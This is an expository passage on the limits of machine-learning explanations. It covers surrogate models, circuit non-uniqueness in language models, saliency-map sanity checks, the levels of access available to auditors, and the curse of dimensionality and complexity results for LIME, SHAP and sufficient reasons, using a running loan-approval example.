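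Now suppose both lenders start grading each advantage from 0 to 1. Lender A approves an applicant who scores 0.7 on every advantage, and lender B refuses. The models always differed in this way, but nobody could have discovered it by querying them with yes-or-no records.

"Same behaviour" therefore means the same behaviour on a stated set of inputs. As a surrogate for B, model A has a fidelity of 100 percent on the eight original records, but only about 78 percent if every combination of grades is equally likely.

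If the lenders' systems accept grades, ten random queries have a better than 90 percent chance of including a record on which A and B disagree. Queries can therefore rule out a proposed process, as long as someone tries the right kind of input and the system accepts it.

Different processes can give the same output for every possible input. Suppose a lender C adds up an applicant's shortfalls, each equal to 1 minus the grade, and refuses when the total reaches 1.5. This is equivalent to A's test, so no query could distinguish them. Applicants have no reason to care about the difference, but engineers do, because the same change can affect the two lenders differently. If both add a fourth yes-or-no input and keep their thresholds, A will approve anyone with two of the four advantages, while C will require three.

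### Rudin's dilemma

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that a surrogate that always agrees with the model it explains could replace that model, as Edwards and Veale also noted. A surrogate that agrees only 90 percent of the time is wrong about the model 10 percent of the time. Rudin concludes that people who cannot tell when it is wrong should trust neither the explanation nor the model.

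A surrogate can agree perfectly with a model and still be impractical as a replacement. Lal and Mithal's full rule list for a small income network matched the network perfectly but had thousands of rules. If a short surrogate matches perfectly, it is hard to see why the owner should keep the complex model.

Rudin would go further and build simple models from the start. She reports that a list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors. COMPAS is a proprietary system that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1 percent. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes her proposal that nobody may use a black box for high-stakes decisions without proving that no interpretable model is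 similarly accurate. Her evidence is stronger for tables of meaningful inputs, such as credit records, than for images and text.

A surrogate's disagreements with the model are easier to deal with than one might expect from the 10 percent figure. Anyone with query access can submit Ana's record to both and discard the explanation if their outputs differ. Cases where they agree are harder, because a surrogate can produce the same output as the model for different reasons.

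Rudin gives the example of the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a linear model to COMPAS. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a surrogate that uses race could imitate COMPAS well even if COMPAS itself used only age and criminal history, which Rudin considers entirely possible.

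This is a good objection to surrogates but a weaker one to queries. Someone who could query such a system could submit the same record twice, changing only the defendant's race. If the form had no field for race, the system could not be using it directly. A controlled query is an experiment, so it can separate the effects of inputs that always vary together in collected records. Finding out whether the other inputs put one group at a disadvantage would still require data about real defendants.

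What-if answers from the model also avoid the dilemma, because they involve no surrogate. If Ana removes the default from her record and the model approves the edited record, that result is true of the model whether it has one unit or three pair detectors. But the result covers only the two records she compared, and an explanation that generalises from them can again be wrong.

A surrogate can be useful even if it doesn't describe the mechanism. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare surrogates to scientific models such as Newtonian physics, which works for most everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Engineers can rely on it if they know these limits. Similarly, "at least two of three" reliably predicts lender B's decisions on yes-or-no applications but not on graded ones. Mittelstadt and colleagues complain that researchers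 rarely test where their surrogates fail, and that a surrogate can mislead people who don't know its limits.

An explanation therefore does not always need to describe how the model decides. Ana can plan her next application without knowing this, but an engineer needs to know it to add an input to the model safely.

### Whether internal explanations are unique

An engineer with internal access could tell whether a lender's model uses pair detectors by checking whether it has one unit or three. Large networks have too many parts to inspect this way, so researchers simplify them, often by looking for a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces a particular behaviour. The argument against queries also applies to circuits, because if several circuits pass the same tests, those tests cannot establish which one describes the process.

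In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of about 45,500.

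They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for units whose states matched the algorithms' steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network and compared the results. They found 159 perfect matches across the two algorithms, with at least one for each.

Larger networks had more explanations. The median was 38 when the hidden layers had two units each and 910,000 when they had five. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but no network had exactly one.

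Part of this ambiguity comes from testing a circuit by itself, which shows what part of the network could do but not necessarily what the whole network does. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that would require an explanation to also justify leaving out the remaining parts. They also point out that uniqueness may not matter if people want an explanation only for prediction or control. Mittelstadt and colleagues defend surrogates in the same way.

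Language models have the same problem. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how GPT-2, a small language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They searched for a circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The two circuits contained 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections and shared only 96.

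Each circuit ranked the right name above the other in every test sentence. When the experimenters removed either circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to about 46 percent, no better than guessing between the two names. Each circuit therefore looked both sufficient and necessary, so a researcher who had found only one would have had good reason to call it the mechanism.

Circuits with different parts may still carry out the same process. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a copying task, varying how common the copied tokens were. In this task, the model sees a sequence such as A B C D and must continue with D when A B C appears again. Connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others, even though the circuits looked specialised for common or rare tokens. In every model except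 the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 percent of their performance.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small networks to follow two different rules, and the tests distinguished the rules. The result is good evidence against counting mechanisms by counting circuits, but it doesn't establish which circuit to present as the explanation.

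Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used two-step questions to measure how much of a selected group of neurons is necessary. One such question requires getting from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to its capital. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to the values they had when the model answered only the first step. In 28 of 32 cases across three models, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "France", to the correct one. Changing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

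Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident and in 4 of the 13 where it was more confident, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that switching neurons off, a common test, gives weak evidence of what information they store. Switching off 12 selected neurons reduced a model's preference for the right capital city by 27 percent, while switching off random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from questions about other cities hardly changed the answer, so there was no evidence that they stored information about the city. Replacing one piece of information with another is therefore a better test than switching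 neurons off. Lindsey and colleagues did this when they swapped Texas for California.

The results also depend on which parts researchers choose. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components are consistent across examples of a task but similar across tasks, while circuits made of neurons are specific to a task but vary from one example to the next. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes guarantees that a circuit will remain stable when researchers slightly change the examples they use to find it.

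### Explanations that barely depend on the model

A method can use a model's weights and still produce an explanation that hardly depends on them. The best-known cases are saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly most affected a classifier's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested these maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones in 17 stages, starting at the output, and comparing the maps before and after.

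Maps based on simple gradients changed, as they should, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses the gradients at a late layer. But Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works backwards, gave nearly the same map at every stage. With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird in one picture stayed visible, but the signed scores soon stopped correlating with the original ones.

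The experimenters also trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks memorised wrong answers and could only guess about new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the images. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using any model. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed the checks.

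Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later questioned these checks in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They point out that if a picture contains only a handwritten digit, even a random network may highlight the digit. The maps for the trained and random networks would then agree even if the method had no fault. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the two maps should differ, such as recognising whether the bottom half of a digit is missing, and Guided Backpropagation passed.

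Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that a method can do well on these checks by producing random noise, since one noisy map never resembles another. They also note that randomising the layers near the output leaves the earlier layers intact. If those layers don't use part of an image, the whole network can't use it either, so a good map should stay partly the same. In their own test, they blurred parts of an image and measured the effect on the output. Guided Backpropagation predicted these effects much better than simple gradients did, reversing the ranking from 2018.

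The checks can therefore raise suspicion about a method, but passing them is weak evidence that its maps are accurate. The same concern now applies to the features that researchers find in language models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared fully trained versions of a common kind of sparse dictionary with versions that had some parts fixed at random values or kept close to a random starting point.

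| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the model's activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

They also created artificial data from 3,200 known features. In a version where some features were much more common than others, all four dictionary designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features and the best recovered 43 percent. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports surprisingly similar interpretability scores for trained language models and ones with random weights. A readable label and a good score are therefore not enough to show that a feature is part of the model's process, though these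 results don't prove that the features researchers have found are meaningless.

### What auditors can establish

Auditors examine a system to find risks or check an owner's claims about it, so they need to know how much their access allows them to conclude. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main levels of access. Applied to the two lenders, they would allow the following:

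| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | The lenders agree on all eight yes-or-no records |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the activity of certain units | One of B's units responds only to income and a clean record |
| White-box | Weights, activity and gradients, and the ability to train the model further | B refuses (0.7, 0.7, 0.7), even if nobody has submitted such a record |
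| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data and the owner's own tests | Why B chose pair detectors and whether it tested them on graded records |

They also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights.

Black-box results have the advantage of describing the system people actually deal with. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit because its results match how the system would behave in practice. If a query shows that lender B refuses an applicant, no theory about B's internals can overturn that finding.

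It is much harder to show with queries that a failure never happens than that it sometimes does. Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. An auditor can try all eight of the original lender's records, but cannot try every input to a language model. Casper and colleagues also warn that many black-box methods for counterfactual explanations mislead people about which inputs cause which outputs, and that a model's owner can make outside explanations misleading.

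Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot flatters its users' political views. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for flattery. An auditor with internal access could train a classifier to tell from the model's internal activity whether a user had declared conservative or liberal views. If the classifier failed, Casper and colleagues would regard this as stronger evidence that the chatbot treats both groups alike. That evidence would depend on the classifier's quality, since a better one might find a difference.

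For some models, internal access makes it possible to prove that no input within a given distance would get a different decision. Morales, Gisolfi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Robust Model-Centric Explanations for Critical Decision-Making*, trained a random forest of ten trees to diagnose breast tumours from 30 measurements. They translated the forest into logical formulas and used a solver to check whether any record within a small distance of a patient's would get the opposite diagnosis. If the solver proved that none would, they increased the distance by 1 percent and checked again. The first counterfactual (a record with the opposite diagnosis) found after such a proof is at most about 1 percent farther away than the nearest one possible. Someone using only queries might find the same counterfactual, but could not normally prove that there was no closer one.

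Two auditors with full access to a language model may still disagree. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested whether circuits could support the descriptions of a system's general logic that the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The test used GPT-2 and Chen and colleagues' sentence-completion task. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, and 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed procedure turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers were responsible and how widely the work was spread.

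Two analyses chosen at random gave different statements 73.2 percent of the time. The most common statement (41.1 percent) attributed the behaviour mainly to the early layers. The next most common (28.5 percent) attributed it to the late layers. When the analyses evaluated circuits in the same way, the rate of disagreement fell to 59.4 percent. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and considered only which layers they named, the rate was still 27.1 percent.

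Mahale's circuits also behaved differently from one another, unlike those of Bayat Makou and colleagues, possibly because they changed the inputs and kept the method fixed, while Mahale changed the method. Mahale's study covers one small model and one task. At equal sizes, its circuits disagreed less than random ones did. They contained real information about the model, but too little for auditors to rely on one analysis.

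Auditors can learn more by combining the two kinds of access. By inspecting lender B's weights, an auditor could find the pair detectors and identify (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) as a record worth trying. Submitting that record to the running system would then confirm the refusal and give the auditor some evidence that the model lender B handed over is the one it uses.

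## What many input variables do to each kind of explanation

The lender's three yes-or-no inputs allow only eight possible applicants, but 100 such inputs would allow about 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion applicants per second would take some 40 trillion years to get through them all. The difficulties that come with many variables are usually called the "curse of dimensionality", since each variable counts as one dimension.

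Numerical variables cause the same problem in another form. Suppose a lender wants to compare an applicant with similar customers. It rescales every variable to run from 0 to 1, and its customers are spread evenly across the space of possible values. It then draws a cube around the applicant's record, equally wide in every variable.

| Variables | Width of a cube that holds 1 percent of customers | Share of customers in a cube of width 0.1 |
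|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 1 in 100 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 100 | 0.955 | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ |

With ten variables, the cube must cover 63 percent of each range to take in 1 percent of the customers. If incomes run from zero to €100,000, two of the applicant's "neighbours" could have incomes €60,000 apart. With 100 variables, the cube must cover almost all of each range. A narrow cube would contain only similar people, but with 10,000 customers, it would almost certainly be empty. Real customers are less scattered than this because variables such as age and income are correlated, but the trend is the same.

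Edwards and Veale cite the curse of dimensionality as a reason to explain the region around one record instead of the whole model. The table shows the limits of that advice, because with enough variables the region around a record is either nearly the whole space or nearly empty.

Having many input variables causes four problems. Explanations become unstable because a sample covers little of the input space. The invented records that many methods rely on become unrealistic. Accurate explanations become too long to use, and individual variables may mean nothing to a person.

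### Neighbourhoods that are no longer local

LIME fits a weighted sum to a model's answers on altered copies of a record, and it depends on telling near copies from distant ones. With 100 yes-or-no inputs, a record filled in at random will differ from the applicant's in about 50 places. More than 99 percent of such records will differ in 35 to 65 places, so hardly any are much closer or farther away than the rest.

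LIME's usual settings add to the difficulty because they widen the neighbourhood as variables are added. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* gives the default width as σ = ¾√n for n variables. Under the weighting formula exp(−D² ÷ σ²), a copy that differs from the applicant only in income, by two standard deviations, gets a weight of 0.03 if there are two variables and 0.93 if there are 100, almost as much as an exact copy.

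Visani, Bagli and colleagues saw the effect in a credit-scoring model with 100 variables (*Statistical stability indices for LIME*, 2020). The model predicted well, but LIME gave almost all the variables about the same low importance. Asking for a shorter explanation would not have helped, because LIME weights the copies before it selects variables.

A user can narrow the neighbourhood, but then only a few copies carry much weight and the result depends on which ones LIME draws. People usually use LIME because they do not know the shape of the decision boundary. According to *Green LIME* (2025), a strongly curved boundary calls for a small width, and a reasonable width is difficult or impossible to choose without knowing the boundary's shape.

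*S-LIME* (2021) demonstrates the resulting instability with a random forest of 500 trees trained on breast cancer data. The experimenters explained the same prediction 100 times, listing the five most important variables each time. Only three variables appeared consistently, so a doctor who reran the explanation for the same patient could get a different list.

Visani and colleagues propose two measures that would detect this. The first is the share of selected variables that two runs have in common, averaged over every pair of runs. If each run selects five variables, and three always appear while the other two never match, the score is 60 percent. The second tests whether the variables' weights agree between runs, allowing for sampling error. Anyone who can query the model can calculate both, but they have to repeat the explanation to do so.

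Drawing more copies makes runs agree, so S-LIME increases the number until they do. But the explanation may still not be local, because if every copy has nearly the same weight, a large enough sample will produce the same average over the whole model each time. Agreement also depends on the kind of surrogate. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes linear surrogates as highly stable but too simple, while more flexible ones fit better and may vary more between runs. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey, notes that explanations can also change after a small change to the input or the model, which repeated runs on one record would not detect.

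Some errors remain even with unlimited computation. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) study models that use different variables in different regions. Suppose a lender's model scores employees only on whether they have been in their job for long, and self-employed people only on whether they have many contracts. Half of the applicants are self-employed, half have been in their job for long, half have many contracts, and these three inputs are independent. If an employee has many contracts from evening work, those contracts get a Shapley value of +0.125, although the model ignores contracts for employees.

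The score is calculated correctly. A Shapley value compares the employee with the average applicant, and contracts matter for the half of applicants who are self-employed. But an employee who reads the score will conclude that the contracts helped. Amoukou and Brunel prove that local Shapley values can credit irrelevant variables in this way for a broad class of models made of linear pieces, and they find a similar failure in LIME.

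### Records of people who could not exist

When LIME makes altered copies of a row in a table, it draws each variable separately and ignores how the variables are related. The more variables there are, the more likely a copy is to contain an implausible combination. If ten variables form five related pairs, such as age and years in work, and a random draw gives each pair a plausible combination 95 percent of the time, about 77 percent of the copies will be plausible in every pair. With 100 variables in 50 such pairs, only about 8 percent will be.

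The model also returns an answer for the other 92 percent, but its training data contained no records like these. A surrogate fitted to the answers will mostly describe the model's answers for people who could not exist, so two lenders' models could give the same answer for every real applicant and still get different explanations.

One response is to replace LIME's invented copies with training records, as in a version described by Visani and colleagues. This version gives the same result every time, but it may fit the model badly where there are few records. With 100 variables, few records are close to any one person's.

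Another response is to fill in missing variables with values that fit the known ones. This avoids impossible records but makes the scores ambiguous, because a variable the model ignores can receive one. Suppose a model uses income and ignores postcode, and people in one postcode tend to be rich. Knowing that someone lives there raises their expected income and therefore the model's expected output, so the postcode receives a score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite two earlier studies in which this version of SHAP gave large scores to completely irrelevant variables. The choice is between describing the model, including its behaviour on impossible records, and describing patterns in the data that the model may not use.

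Counterfactuals have the same weakness. Morales and colleagues, who used a solver to find the nearest record with the opposite diagnosis, note that their method can return a record in a region with no data. One of their counterfactuals for a breast tumour changes seven of 30 measurements. Some of the 30 are closely related, such as the average and the worst value of the same property, so changing one without the other may describe a tumour that cannot occur. The solver's proof that no other counterfactual is much nearer does not show that such a tumour is possible.

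### Explanations too long to use

Seven simultaneous changes are already hard to take in, and exact explanations, such as sufficient reasons, can be far longer. A sufficient reason is a set of input values that determines the decision whatever the other inputs are. Ana's past default and short residence are a sufficient reason for her refusal, because with both she cannot reach two advantages.

Now suppose a lender has 101 yes-or-no inputs and approves anyone with at least 51 advantages. The rule is as simple as before, but every sufficient reason for a refusal must list at least 51 missing advantages. An applicant with no advantages has about 2 × 10²⁹ sufficient reasons that list exactly 51, and the model provides no basis for choosing among them.

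Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, note that researchers relax the definition for this reason. A relaxed explanation only has to settle the decision with a stated probability, such as 95 percent, when the other inputs vary at random. If each other input is equally likely to be yes or no, 16 missing advantages are enough for the lender with 101 inputs. That is far fewer than 51 but still a long list for a letter, and in up to one case in 20 the lender would approve an applicant despite all the listed facts.

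The usual way to shorten an explanation is to show only the largest few scores. This works when a few variables dominate, but for this lender any short list would be arbitrary, because all 101 inputs count equally. Edwards and Veale observe that explanations work best for tasks with few variables that combine in simple ways, and that systems with more variables typically perform better. They expect a trade-off between performance and explanation. Rudin disputes this for tabular data with meaningful variables.

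### Variables that match no human concept

The length of the list matters more because some of the variables on it are hard to make sense of. In 2017, Edwards and Veale cited LinkedIn's claim, in a 2014 presentation, that it held more than 100,000 variables on every user. They point out that, unlike age, many variables of this kind are traces of behaviour, such as how long a person takes to click, how long they spend reading, or text they type and then delete.

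Input variables can help a model predict without corresponding to anything a person would recognise as a reason. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that she would have got the loan if she had clicked 0.3 seconds later. This counterfactual is short, stable and correct, and it describes a person who could exist, but the applicant still could not tell whether the decision was sensible or what the timing was supposed to reveal about her. Edwards and Veale ask whether people have the mental categories to understand such data.

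Images and text are partial exceptions. A colour image enters a model as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, which makes 3,072 for even a small 32-by-32 picture. People cannot read such a list, but they can take in thousands of pixels together by looking at the picture, so an explanation can highlight a region instead of listing scores. Words carry meaning individually, so Edwards and Veale think it would be useful to show a job applicant which words in a cover letter would have changed the outcome.

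This makes long explanations readable but not necessarily correct. A picture partly covered by a grey square, or a sentence missing a word, may be unlike anything in the training data.

### What feature attributions cannot establish

Applicants often use an attribution to answer a practical question, such as whether a higher income would help. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a large family of methods cannot reliably answer it. The family includes SHAP and integrated gradients, and its members share two properties:

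- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the record and its average output for the baseline.
- Linearity: if a model only adds up separate functions of each variable, each variable's score depends only on its own function.

The difficulty arises even with one variable. Three models estimate the probability of repayment from income alone. The applicant earns €30,000, and the baseline is a person who earns €50,000. Because income is the only variable, completeness requires its score for each model to equal the difference between that model's outputs for the applicant and the baseline.

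| Model | Output at €30,000 | Effect of earning slightly more | Output at €50,000 | Score for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | rises | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | falls, then rises later | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| C | 0.4 | rises | 0.2 | +0.2 |

Models A and B have the same score, but a small raise would help under A and hurt under B. Models A and C behave identically near €30,000 but have opposite scores. The score depends on how the model behaves at €50,000, which may be unrelated to the effect of a small raise.

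The theorem generalises this. Somebody sees only the scores and has to decide between two possible behaviours of the model near the record, such as rising and falling. Call the worst-case probability of recognising a rising model the specificity, and the worst-case probability of recognising a falling one the sensitivity. For every way of deciding from complete and linear scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

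Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, which meets this limit. The proof shows that for any behaviour near the record and any score, some model has both, because one can change the model's behaviour far from the record until it gets that score.

Two assumptions are necessary. First, the variable must be able to vary around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the range in question. Second, the family of possible models must be rich enough to contain those bent versions, a condition that neural networks of moderate size meet.

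The result concerns the worst case. It means nobody can rely on SHAP scores for this purpose without knowing more about the model, but it does not imply that every score misleads. Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result for a very simple family of curves, where the sign of the score is wrong at least a quarter of the time.

They then tested neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks, took 20 records, and compared what the scores implied with what the network did when they varied one input by up to 10 percent of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME, which are not complete, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing, so displaying an explanation as a picture did not make it informative about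 the model.

The theorem still allows for reliable scores when the model is linear and reliable gradients when the changes are extremely small. One can test larger changes by querying the model. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and one wants to detect whether a 5 percent change in one variable can move the output by more than 1 percent. Five random queries will detect this with a probability of 92 percent and never raise a false alarm.

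Testing ten variables together takes roughly 20,000 queries for a similar result. Each extra variable multiplies that number by about 2.5, so 20 variables would take around 200 million. The theorem holds even for a single variable, but the curse of dimensionality means that the most dependable alternative requires a very large number of queries when there are many variables. A person like Ana can avoid most of these queries by asking about one change at a time.

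### How hard explanations are to compute

A cleverer method might find an exact explanation without trying every combination. Computer scientists have studied when this is possible, assuming that the program has the whole model and not just query access. They call a problem easy if the solution time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For the problems called hard here, no method that fast exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The problems called very hard belong to classes that researchers believe are even harder.

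*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to answer questions about one record for different types of model. Finding the fewest changes to a record that reverse the decision is easy for decision trees and linear models and hard for neural networks. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) adds the corresponding questions about the whole model. A sufficient reason for the whole model is a set of input variables whose values settle the decision for every possible record.

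| Question | Scope | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do these inputs settle the decision? | One record | easy | easy | hard |
| | Whole model | easy | hard | hard |
| What is the smallest set that settles it? | One record | hard | easy | very hard |
| | Whole model | easy | hard | hard |
| Can changing this input alone reverse the decision? | One record | easy | easy | easy |
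| | Every record | easy | easy | hard |
| What share of records with these values get the same decision? | One record | easy | very hard | very hard |
| | Whole model | easy | very hard | very hard |

For linear models, explaining the decision on one record is often easier than explaining the whole model. Each input contributes its weight times its value, so a program can sort the contributions and add them, largest first, until the remaining inputs could not reverse the decision. No single ordering works for every record, which makes the whole model hard to explain.

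The pattern reverses for the smallest sufficient set in trees and neural networks. One record, like the applicant with no advantages, can have an enormous number of sufficient reasons that cannot be shortened, and finding the smallest may mean searching through them. The whole model has exactly one, so a program can find it by dropping unneeded inputs one at a time, in any order.

This does not mean that the whole model is easier to understand. The answer to the easy question is much less informative than the answer to the hard one, because the unique set only lists every input that ever affects a decision. For the original lender, it contains all three inputs, and for a large model it may contain nearly all of them.

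Relaxed explanations, which only need to settle the decision with a given probability, are more informative but lose the uniqueness. Bassan, Huang and Katz found that the whole-model version is still easier, and the original lender's model illustrates why. If all eight applicants are equally likely and nothing is fixed, the chance of refusal, Ana's outcome, is 50 percent. Fixing her steady income lowers it to 25 percent. Adding a true fact about Ana thus makes the explanation worse, so a program that adds or removes one fact at a time can get stuck.

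Averaged over all applicants, the chance that a random applicant who shares the fixed values also shares the decision never falls as more inputs are fixed. For the lender, this average is 50 percent with no inputs fixed, 62.5 percent with one, 75 percent with two and 100 percent with three. A program can therefore start with all the inputs, repeatedly drop the one that matters least, and stop when the next removal would take the average below the target. With a target of 75 percent, it will keep two of the lender's inputs, and any two meet the target.

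Bassan and colleagues prove that this procedure is efficient for any model whose output can be computed quickly, including a neural network, if the average is taken over a fixed set of records. The version for one record is still hard for neural networks and tree ensembles. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm for that version can even guarantee a set within a fixed multiple of the shortest length.

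Simple models can become hard to explain when combined. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) show in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that explanations become hard to compute with only two linear models voting together. With a small number of decision trees, several kinds of explanation remain manageable to compute. Shrinking the trees does not help if there are still many of them, so an owner who wants an explainable forest should reduce the number of trees before shortening them.

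Hardness is also a worst-case property, and solvers often succeed on particular models, as Morales and colleagues' solver did on a forest of ten trees. An explanation that is easy to compute may still be hard for people to understand, and Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability. The results do rule out a general, efficient method that finds the shortest exact explanation of every neural network's decisions.

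### Whether internal access avoids the problem

Decompositional methods examine a model's parts, so they don't need to sample the space of inputs. This is an advantage when measuring the effects of small changes to the inputs. An outsider would need about 100,000 queries to estimate a single gradient of a model with as many variables as LinkedIn reported, while someone with the weights can calculate it with one forward and one backward pass. In a network of ReLU units, the weights also give the exact linear formula that applies around a record. That formula would correctly ignore an employee's contracts, but it may stop applying a short distance from the record.

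Larger questions are subject to the complexity results, which apply even with full access to the weights. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, reports an early result of this kind from 1996, which found that extracting rules from a trained network is hard in many cases, as is learning them directly from the data.

The same four problems appear among the internal parts of language models. Anthropic's transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, which can form about 450 trillion pairs. Nobody can test every pair, so researchers examine the features that are active on particular prompts, and their conclusions depend on which prompts they choose. When they switch features off or swap them, they may put the model into an internal state that no real text produces, the equivalent of an applicant who could not exist. Their diagrams are readable only after a program removes most of the connections,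 and many features have no clear label.

The choice of parts matters as much as the width of LIME's neighbourhood. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that researchers looking for a circuit must first decide what counts as its smallest part, and usually assume that each part performs exactly one operation. Methods that look for a match to a proposed algorithm cannot find an algorithm that nobody has proposed.

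### Regions, groups and concepts

The simplest remedy is to use fewer variables. Visani and colleagues leave it to the practitioner to reduce the number of variables before training a model that LIME will explain. Other remedies keep the same model and change the explanation.

Better surrogates have brought modest gains. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* tests HF-LIME, a replacement for LIME's linear surrogate, on three kinds of classifier. HF-LIME had lower error than LIME, and its error varied less from record to record. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* tests a smooth kind of decision tree as the surrogate for a network with four hidden layers, on eight datasets. The tree's explanations were more expressive than linear ones and varied only moderately between runs. These datasets have between four and several dozen variables, so the results are weak evidence about models with thousands.

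Amoukou and Brunel explain regions instead of single records. Their method, R-LOCO, works as follows:

1. Train a model on all the variables, then train another without each variable in turn.
2. For each record, measure how much worse the prediction gets when a variable is missing.
3. Group records for which the same variables matter.
4. Assign a new record to the nearest group and give it that group's average scores.

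In the earlier example, employees and self-employed people would ideally form separate groups, and an employee's explanation would leave out contracts. Amoukou and Brunel report that R-LOCO's attributions are more faithful than those of local methods and avoid their instability. Everyone in a region gets the same explanation, so R-LOCO is a compromise between subject-centric and model-centric explanation.

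One drawback of this compromise is that the scores measure how much a variable helps to predict the true outcome across retrained models, which may differ from how one particular model uses it. The method also requires 101 rounds of training for a model with 100 variables. Its last step relies on distances between records, so the curse of dimensionality can return when there are many variables. An unusual applicant such as Tomas, whose record lies in a small region where the model refuses people, could be grouped with people whom the model treats quite differently.

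Grouping variables instead of people shortens explanations and sometimes makes them more accurate. Suppose a lender approves only applicants who submit both a payslip and a bank statement. Splitting the credit equally gives each document a score of 0.5, which wrongly suggests that removing one would halve the output, when removing either reduces it to zero. A single score of 1 for the pair is exact. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores cannot represent some extremely simple functions with just one group of correlated variables, while scores for groups can. This complements the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which relies on models with more complicated shapes and offers no such fix for attributions.

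Even 20 variables can form about a million groups, so a method that groups variables must either learn which groups to use or take them from people who know the subject. A badly chosen group can hide a variable that matters by itself, such as a protected characteristic placed among dozens of harmless ones.

Concept-based explanations also give each group a name that people already use. A lender might summarise 40 variables about bank transactions as "irregular income" and report how the decision depends on that. The name is justified only if the 40 variables track irregular income and the model responds to them as a unit. Researchers can check this inside a language model by changing a group of features and observing the output, as Patel and colleagues did with groups for states and countries. Their method worked well on questions with a known intermediate concept, but much less well on ordinary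 sentences without one.

Variables such as click timings are the hardest to explain this way. A lender could group them all under "browsing behaviour" and produce a short, readable explanation. An applicant would then know where the data came from, but not why slow clicking should count against her.

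## How much of a model its explanations reveal

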